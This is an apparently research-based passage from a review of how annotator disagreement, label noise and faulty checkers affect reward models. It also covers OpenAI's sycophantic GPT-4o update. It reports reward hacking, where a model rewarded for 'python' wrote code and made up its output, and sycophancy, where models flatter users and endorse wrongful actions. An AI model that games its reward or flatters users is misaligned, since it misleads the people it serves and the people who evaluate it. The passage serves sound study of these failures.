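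The results also depend on who the annotators are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and another ranked four places lower among those in the United States. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the models they saw.

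For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Personal traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%. Someone's background therefore predicts their ratings only weakly, but hiring annotators mainly from one group could still shift the average in a consistent direction.

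### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of the divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
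| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or text under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two versions of a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
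| The model's abilities | Declining a garbled sum or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | A mistaken claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The examples support this conclusion, since someone who wants a quick recommendation and someone who wants a full discussion can disagree about the necklace answers without either being wrong. However, the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking annotators for their reasons. Even when two answers differ in length, annotators may have disagreed because one of them was careless. Answers probably also differ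 in length in many pairs on which annotators agree, so the figures would be more informative alongside the same count for those pairs.

### How reward models treat divided votes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split between annotators should produce a reward gap of zero. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn this. They trained some models on the majority vote for each pair and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. If the models capture disagreement, the reward gaps should be smaller for controversial pairs.

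The researchers calculated AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of answers with strongly diverging preferences has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen pair without them. Guessing would score 0.5. Every standard reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including two large ones that the paper describes as state of the art, so the models favoured one answer about as firmly when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

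Training on every label made the reward model less confident in general, but the model still didn't learn which pairs divide people. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% for pairs on which annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% for pairs that most of them called a tie. Reward models that predict a spread of scores detected divided pairs better than chance, so the texts do contain some clues. A policy trained on a standard reward model may therefore learn one group's taste as if everyone shared it, and that group need not be the majority because of the Borda-count effect.

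Language models that developers use as judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, one such judge named a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs on which annotators agreed. It also named a winner in 43% of the pairs that people called ties. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In a separate test with underspecified requests, answers that covered several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, while answers that asked the user to clarify scored 6.9.

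### When one person gives conflicting ratings

Some disagreement between people may arise because individuals do not have stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on research into opinion surveys. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political questions at different times gave answers that were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of response that do not express a settled preference:

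- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to give one to complete the task. One PRISM participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever stands out at the time. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive.
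- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the rating process, such as a misread answer. One participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

To estimate how common inconsistency is, the team used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

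Many of these pairs may have deserved different scores. Of the 136 in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, so about half compared different answers to the same prompt. A robustness check in the same paper found a rate of 55% across about 44,000 PRISM pairs. Changing how similar the prompts had to be barely affected this rate, which suggests that the larger pool also contains many different answers to the same prompt.

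The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the pairs. For example, they considered a request for graphic details of cruelty to a cat worse than a request for a general description. In 106 cases, the annotator agreed with them and rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. Not counting these cases as inconsistent lowers the rate from 35.7% to about 20%.

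The other three pairs are better evidence because each makes nearly the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm rating for each wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts about Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

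One annotator rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Most people reacted less strongly, but the average fell by 15 points, so the change of wording tended to lower ratings. Part of that shift may be justified, because one version asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while the other asks how to maximise power output. For the app, many individual ratings changed a lot, but the changes almost cancelled out. The changes for the app therefore look more like random error, while those for the reactor have a systematic component. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more common.

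The team also examined 44 pairs of PRISM ratings in which the same person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. Because the team selected only pairs with differences this large, these proportions do not show how common each type is among all repeated ratings.

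The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria was whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. Some repeated ratings may not have come from separate occasions. After the opening message of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model together, and those answers could be identical. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which may mean that the person never moved the slider. If so, those cases would be artifacts, even if the answer was a greeting.

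### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent annotators change the majority verdicts that developers use. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the team used an indirect measure. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

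A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as in general. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated harm about 13 points higher, on average, than the rest. The team then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the threshold. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of the verdicts.

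Its appendix supports a lower figure. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) reached by panels drawn from everyone. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The two results add up to 28 prompts, or about 18.7%, so the headline figure probably combines them. Some reversals would also happen by chance, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, where even a random half of the annotators could tip the verdict.

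The measure may penalise careful annotators. Li and colleagues generated prompts at graded levels of harm, so someone who notices the differences should give a wide range of ratings within a theme. Someone who rates nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary, and this alone could produce a link between high ratings and apparent consistency. Personal traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody knows yet whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model.

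The paper discusses several other explanations for its results, the simplest being that annotators were not paying attention. It reports that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and that it varies with content and wording. This makes general carelessness less likely, but people can pass a check and still lose concentration later.

Another view is that better human models could handle the inconsistency by estimating each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree, and consider it reasonable to train on a weak preference for A if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. But they object to treating people with no preference and people influenced by wording as the same kind of noise. Answers from people with no preference, if they favour neither side, mainly shrink the learned reward gap, as a faulty button does, but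 averaging does not remove an influence of wording that most people share.

Defenders of current practice can also argue that inconsistencies average out in large datasets and that existing systems work well. The audit did not train any reward models, so it does not refute this argument, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that the effect on trained systems is an open question.

### Asking again after three days

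A retest with identical questions avoids many of these difficulties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
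|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If a person chooses their usual favourite with the same probability each time, a repeat rate of 68% implies that this probability is 80% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). About one label in five would then go against the person's usual choice. The real share may be smaller, because someone who called the answers "about the same" the second time also counts as not repeating their choice.

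Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for larger reward gaps. But with so few comparisons, the difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. It would probably be less accurate on slight preferences.

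People can be more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. One point is a quarter of the scale's range, but Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest treating a change of that size as consistent. Different annotators still agreed only modestly about overall similarity, with a score of 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore disagree with each other even when each person's ratings are fairly stable.

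### Estimates of noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many labels are wrong in five common datasets. It used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a trained model's prediction and flags labels that look mistaken.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
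| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flagged label conflicts with the model's prediction, but the model may be wrong. The method probably explains part of the wide range. Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time, which suits HelpSteer, where each answer has its own rating. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, in which "rejected" means only that the other answer was better. A good answer can be rejected if the other was excellent. A model may flag such correct labels because its input doesn't include the other answer.

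In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 annotators agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, whereas the dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. The study tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the chosen and rejected answers and then asked participants for their reasons. Some participants justified the answer they had rejected. Others did not report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they had a real preference even though they missed the change.

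These agreement figures could arise without any mistakes if the two sides have different preferences, so they are not error rates. If instead every comparison has one correct answer and both sides make independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement means that each side is wrong about 25% of the time, and 56.1% agreement means about 33%.

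## Experiments that add errors to preference labels

Audits can show that annotators disagree, but they rarely show which labels are wrong, because there is no agreed set of right answers. Researchers avoid this problem by starting with labels they treat as correct, reversing a known share of them and training on the result. Most of these experiments find that training can withstand a lot of random error, but the results are less reassuring for errors that follow a pattern.

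### Why random flips are often mild

As in the example of the faulty button, random flips shrink the learned gap between two answers but keep their order. For a reward gap of 2, where people prefer the better answer, A, 88% of the time, a flip rate of f changes the recorded share for A to

(1 − f) · 0.88 + f · 0.12

At a flip rate of 20%, this comes to 73%, so the reward model learns a gap of about 1, half the real one.

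The last column of the table shows how many labels a developer needs to be as sure of the order as with clean data. Label errors multiply the distance between the recorded share and 50% by 1 − 2f, and chance variation in that share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. The developer therefore needs at least 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels as with clean data.

| Flip rate | Recorded share for A | Fitted gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
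|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 | at least 2.8 times |
| 30% | 65% | 0.6 | at least 6 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 | at least 25 times |
| 45% | 54% | 0.15 | at least 100 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

With a dataset of fixed size, quality should therefore fall slowly at first and then steeply as the rate approaches 50%.

### Experiments with random flips

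Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found roughly this pattern. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of people, they used a much larger reward model to supply the correct labels and to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

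Each increase of 10 percentage points in the flip rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, where the trained model won more than half of the comparisons. It won fewer than half at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on reward models. They replaced some HelpSteer2 labels, which have seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with levels drawn at random. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Guessing would score about 0.5.

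| Labels randomised | Preferences reversed | Preferences turned into ties | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 0.532 |

The two middle columns follow from the seven-level scale. Three levels favour one answer, three favour the other, and one is a tie, so a random label often favours the right answer by chance. If a tie counts as half a reversal, randomising half the labels is equivalent to a flip rate of 25%. The fall from 0.843 to 0.757 is therefore the effect of getting about a quarter of the labels wrong.

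The damage also varied by subject. With half the labels randomised, the safety score fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while the reasoning score fell from 0.804 to 0.619. With 75% randomised, the reasoning score was higher, at 0.724, so the individual figures are not very precise.

In the largest of these tests, a scaling study by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300,000 pairs of answers. The researchers first had it always choose the answer it scored higher, then made a noisy version by drawing labels at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern fitted the noisy results slightly less closely, explaining about 95% to 96% of the variation under best-of-n, compared with 99% for clean labels. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes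 clear.

The errors could have lowered the curve without changing its shape, so this result does not show that they were harmless. The errors were also unusually easy to handle, because they came from the same formula that the reward models assume. Most would have fallen on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, where choosing the worse one matters least.

### When the data can absorb errors

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, provide a theory of when training tolerates random flips. They represent each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Prompts that call for one response cluster around one direction, and prompts that call for the opposite response cluster around another. Let N be the number of labels and γ a measure of how tight the clusters are (here γ is not the discount factor). For clusters that are far enough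 apart, the guarantee holds if

f ≤ 1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N))

where O(·) hides a constant. After a limited amount of training, the model's error rate on new comparisons is then, with high probability, at most

C · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant C. The flip rate does not appear in this second formula. It determines whether the guarantee applies, but not how good the guarantee is. Tightness makes a large difference: with 512 dimensions, the exponential is 0.47 when γ is 1/8, 0.06 when it is 1/4 and 0.00004 when it is 1/2. For looser clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2f)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This contains the same multiplier as the simple calculation for two answers.

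Im and Li checked the theory by training Llama models on statements that either express or reject a particular attitude. The models were less robust to flipped labels on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions than on another topic, where their representations of the two kinds of statement were further apart. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the distance between the average representations was 5.1 for the safety statements and 18.3 for the other topic. The same flip rate can therefore be harmless for one topic and damaging for another, even within one model.

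### Damage that accuracy does not show

*Aligning to Illusions* reversed randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and trained two types of reward model on the altered data. In the smaller model, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10% and by 4.5 points at 30%. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

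These flips were added to errors already in the dataset. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 30% of all labels would bring the total to 40%, because some reversals would correct existing mistakes. An experiment that starts with real human labels can therefore reach the steep part of the curve at a lower flip rate than one that starts with error-free labels.

Random errors in the labels can also leave a reward model with a systematic preference for longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. At 50%, the labels did not indicate which answer was better, but the models still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

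The study then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers and scored the chosen answers with the model trained on the original labels. By those scores, selection with clean labels improved answers by 0.335 points, but at a flip rate of 50% the improvement was about zero. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress. The scoring model may have learned biases from the original human labels, which this test could not detect.

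Accuracy is also a flawed measure of damage because, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out, it treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some have little effect on policy training and others help. The paper cites evidence that a reward model's accuracy often correlates poorly with the quality of the language model trained on it. The alternative measures it proposes, which weight errors by their likely harm, usually correlated better, though sometimes still weakly. The RewardBench results above are therefore an uncertain guide to how the trained policies would behave.

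### Identical training, different scores

Reward models trained on the same labels can still give different scores. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave noticeably different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Scores were on a scale from 1 to 20, and their median variance across four groups of test questions was between 3.8 and 5.1, so a score typically differed from the average by about 2 points.

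Some of the variation between reward models' scores is harmless, because a model that scores every answer 2 points higher still ranks the answers in the same order. Comparing models by the score gap between two answers removes such offsets. The median variance of the gaps was 1.38 for ordinary chat and 0.01 for reasoning questions, so the models' relative scores differed much more in chat than in reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation partly to limited preference data and partly to randomness in training.

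Variation between training runs can affect the final policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained 80 copies of GPT-2 against the average score of ten reward models. A larger reward model scored 29% of the copies lower than the original GPT-2. When training changed the policy less where the ten reward models disagreed, that share fell to 5%. Variation between runs also makes small differences in label-noise experiments hard to interpret, especially when researchers train only one model at each rate of flipped labels.

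### Errors that follow a pattern

Gao, Alon and Metzler cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the preferences used to train language models are wrong. Random errors would do limited damage across much of that range, but real errors often cluster on particular kinds of answer. The damage depends on the error rate among similar pairs, which can exceed 50% even when the overall rate is low. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, most labels are still right for every kind of pair. If they all fall on the one-fifth of pairs in which a confident false answer is paired with a cautious true one, every label for those pairs is wrong, and the reward model learns to prefer the false answer.

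Two experiments that compared types of error at equal rates seem to disagree. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested three types:

- random flips
- errors that are more likely when two answers are close in quality
- errors from adding a random amount to each answer's score before comparing them

At the same overall flip rate, they found no significant difference in harm. They concluded that the rate of error matters, not the type.

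*Aligning to Illusions* reversed 30% of the labels in three ways and found a large difference. The table shows how often the smaller reward model's preference between two test answers differed from that of a model trained on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | Share of preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| A random 30% | 20% |
| The 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences | 23% |
| The 30% of pairs with the closest preferences | 40% |

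Reversing the closest pairs did almost as much damage as reversing half of all labels at random, which changed 44% of preferences.

The results probably differ because the two experiments added different errors to close pairs. In the first, the chance that the label favored the better answer fell toward 50% for the closest pairs, but never below it. The second experiment reversed every label in the closest group, so the reward model was trained on consistently wrong labels for those pairs.

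This does not explain why reversing close pairs did more harm than reversing clear ones. The study suggests that close pairs provide more of the learning signal. In Bradley–Terry training, a label's influence is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. The influence is 0.5 for an evenly matched pair but only 0.05 for a pair the model already ranks correctly with 95% confidence. But reversing the label on that clear pair would raise its influence to 0.95, so this explanation is incomplete.

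People probably make more mistakes on close pairs, since slight preferences tend to be less stable than strong ones. The harm depends on whether those mistakes are random or biased in the same direction. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested random mistakes, the milder case, in labels that indicate which of two preferences is stronger. Random flips lowered the trained model's win rate, but the method was robust to errors concentrated on preferences of similar strength.

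*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares random and patterned labelling errors in simulated robot tasks. A program labelled pairs of movements, getting 10% to 40% of them wrong. In some tests, errors were more likely when two movements looked alike. In others, they depended on the force in the robot's joints or on how close the reward model's scores were. Some patterns seriously impaired RIME, a training method designed to filter out random errors, and methods with no such filter did better in most settings. But in a walking task, RIME coped better with errors linked to joint force than with random ones, and its advantage grew as the error rate rose.

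### Errors with a shared direction

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call "systematic shift noise", which moves a label by one level on the seven-level scale. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench average was 0.846, about the same as with clean data. They interpret this as robustness to systematic bias, but the test provides little evidence about raters who share a bias, because each label moved up or down with equal probability and so the shifts did not favour either answer. A one-level shift also could not reverse a preference, although it could turn a slight preference into a tie.

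*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calculates the effect of a small bias shared by raters. If two answers are equally good, but a temporary change in the raters' state raises the share choosing one style of answer to 53%, a Bradley–Terry model learns a gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, in favour of that style. This would barely affect one comparison, but if the bias recurs across many prompts, the reward model can learn to favour the style in general. The argument is mathematical and does not establish how large such shifts are among real raters.

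### Errors that a policy can exploit

The clearest experiments on exploitable errors reward the policy directly, using a program that checks whether an answer is correct rather than preference labels. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The correct answers were known, so they could add specific faults to the checker and still measure the models' true accuracy.

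| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate rates of random error | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

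When the checker rejected a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved normally. When it accepted approximate answers, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step, so the models no longer learned anything useful from the rewards. The two trigger words had different effects because a model rewarded for "Certainly" added the word and mostly continued to reason correctly, while one rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up the output.

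The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, because the policy learned to produce those answers. In another comparison, a checker that accepted errors on both sides of the correct number only stopped further improvement, while one that had a lower initial error rate but accepted errors in an uneven pattern caused a collapse.

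A reward model trained on preferences might not learn such a precise fault, and Egashira and colleagues tested only small models on arithmetic. The mechanism could still apply to human feedback. For example, if raters favour flattery, a policy can learn to flatter more often, but it cannot learn to cause a rater's random misclicks.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, finds that systematic errors have much the same effect as random ones when the policy cannot use them to gain reward. In one experiment it describes, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers typical of the model. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

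The review also reports that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with an accuracy of at least 92% improved it. An accuracy of 81% is an error rate of 19%, yet the models that Gao, Alon and Metzler trained still benefited from labels with 45% random errors. The two thresholds are not directly comparable because the tasks and training methods differed, but the error rate that a model tolerates when labels are flipped at random is not a safe standard for choosing a judge.

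## Evidence from deployed chatbots

In the label-noise experiments, researchers chose which errors to add. Once a company releases a chatbot, the errors come from its users, and the company may not notice them until after training on them. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw within five days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each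 conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

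An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the user signal scores it 2 points above. If the user signal has 10% of the total weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.7 points. It still loses by 0.25 at 25%, but wins by 0.2 at 40%. Starting from 10%, a single change that adds 15 percentage points to the user signal's weight would be harmless, but two such changes would reward flattery. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

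OpenAI's tests before the launch gave mixed results. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

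The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was checking the update with the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users favour flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the A/B test.

### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI's explanation combines facts about its own procedures with guesses about cause and effect.

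| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | OpenAI's knowledge of its own training |
| Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and some experts had doubts | Results of OpenAI's tests |
| The changes together weakened the primary reward signal | OpenAI's belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift towards agreement | Described as likely |
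| Changes to memory and fresher data also contributed | An early assessment that they may have |
| Memory of past conversations makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

A shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was more definite, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Repeating the training without the thumbs data and comparing the two models would test this directly, but neither account describes such a comparison. The case is therefore strong evidence that a sycophantic model can pass tests based on users' reactions, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data made the model sycophantic.

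Later research supports the suspicion about memory. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models on messages that invited unjustified agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The profiles described invented people, and the team did not test the April version of GPT-4o.

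OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, refers to documentation of the rollback that also describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

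### Do people's votes favour agreement?

In its explanation, OpenAI assumes that users tend to reward agreeable answers. According to Fortune (2026), a 2024 Anthropic paper similarly described sycophancy as "likely driven in part by human preference judgments". Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this assumption in three datasets of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them, and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

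| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they had made the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, Chatbot Arena's users chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward gap of about 0.36. In Community Alignment the figures were 52% and 0.10. A gap of 0.36 would rarely be enough to rank a bad answer above a good one. But a policy can easily agree with the user in almost any conversation, so it could earn this small reward repeatedly.

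The researchers also conclude that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, for example when the user's claim is true. The Chatbot Arena results fit this conclusion less well than the overall results do. Among the categories the paper lists for that site, agreeable answers had their widest lead, 23 percentage points, when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. The lead was 14 points for valid factual claims. It was 8 points for low-stakes claims and 16 for high-stakes ones. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena is probably the best guide to how users would rate answers with a thumbs button, since it is the only one of the three datasets in which ordinary users vote on their own questions.

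None of these margins proves that people voted for agreement itself. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways. Some categories may also contain little more than 100 comparisons.

Sycophancy can also arise without users' votes. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade answers for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model on the grades. Grading instructions that stressed these qualities produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down.

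In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, but every version trained further to act as an assistant did so more often. This further training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and preference training comes later. The habit therefore comes from the further training, but human preferences may be only part of the cause.

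### Agreement and its effects on users

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. Experiments have also examined which responses people reward when the subject is their own behaviour.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). In one example, which The Decoder reproduces, a user described feelings for a junior colleague. A human reader called the behaviour toxic, while Claude praised the user's "honorable path".

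The models endorsed the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the user far more often than humans, who did so 39% of the time. The headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", seems to mean percentage points, because the study's charts show differences from the human baseline.

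The rates for general advice and for statements about harmful actions count only answers that clearly took a side. The models endorsed harmful actions in 47% of such answers, but a typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all 6,560.

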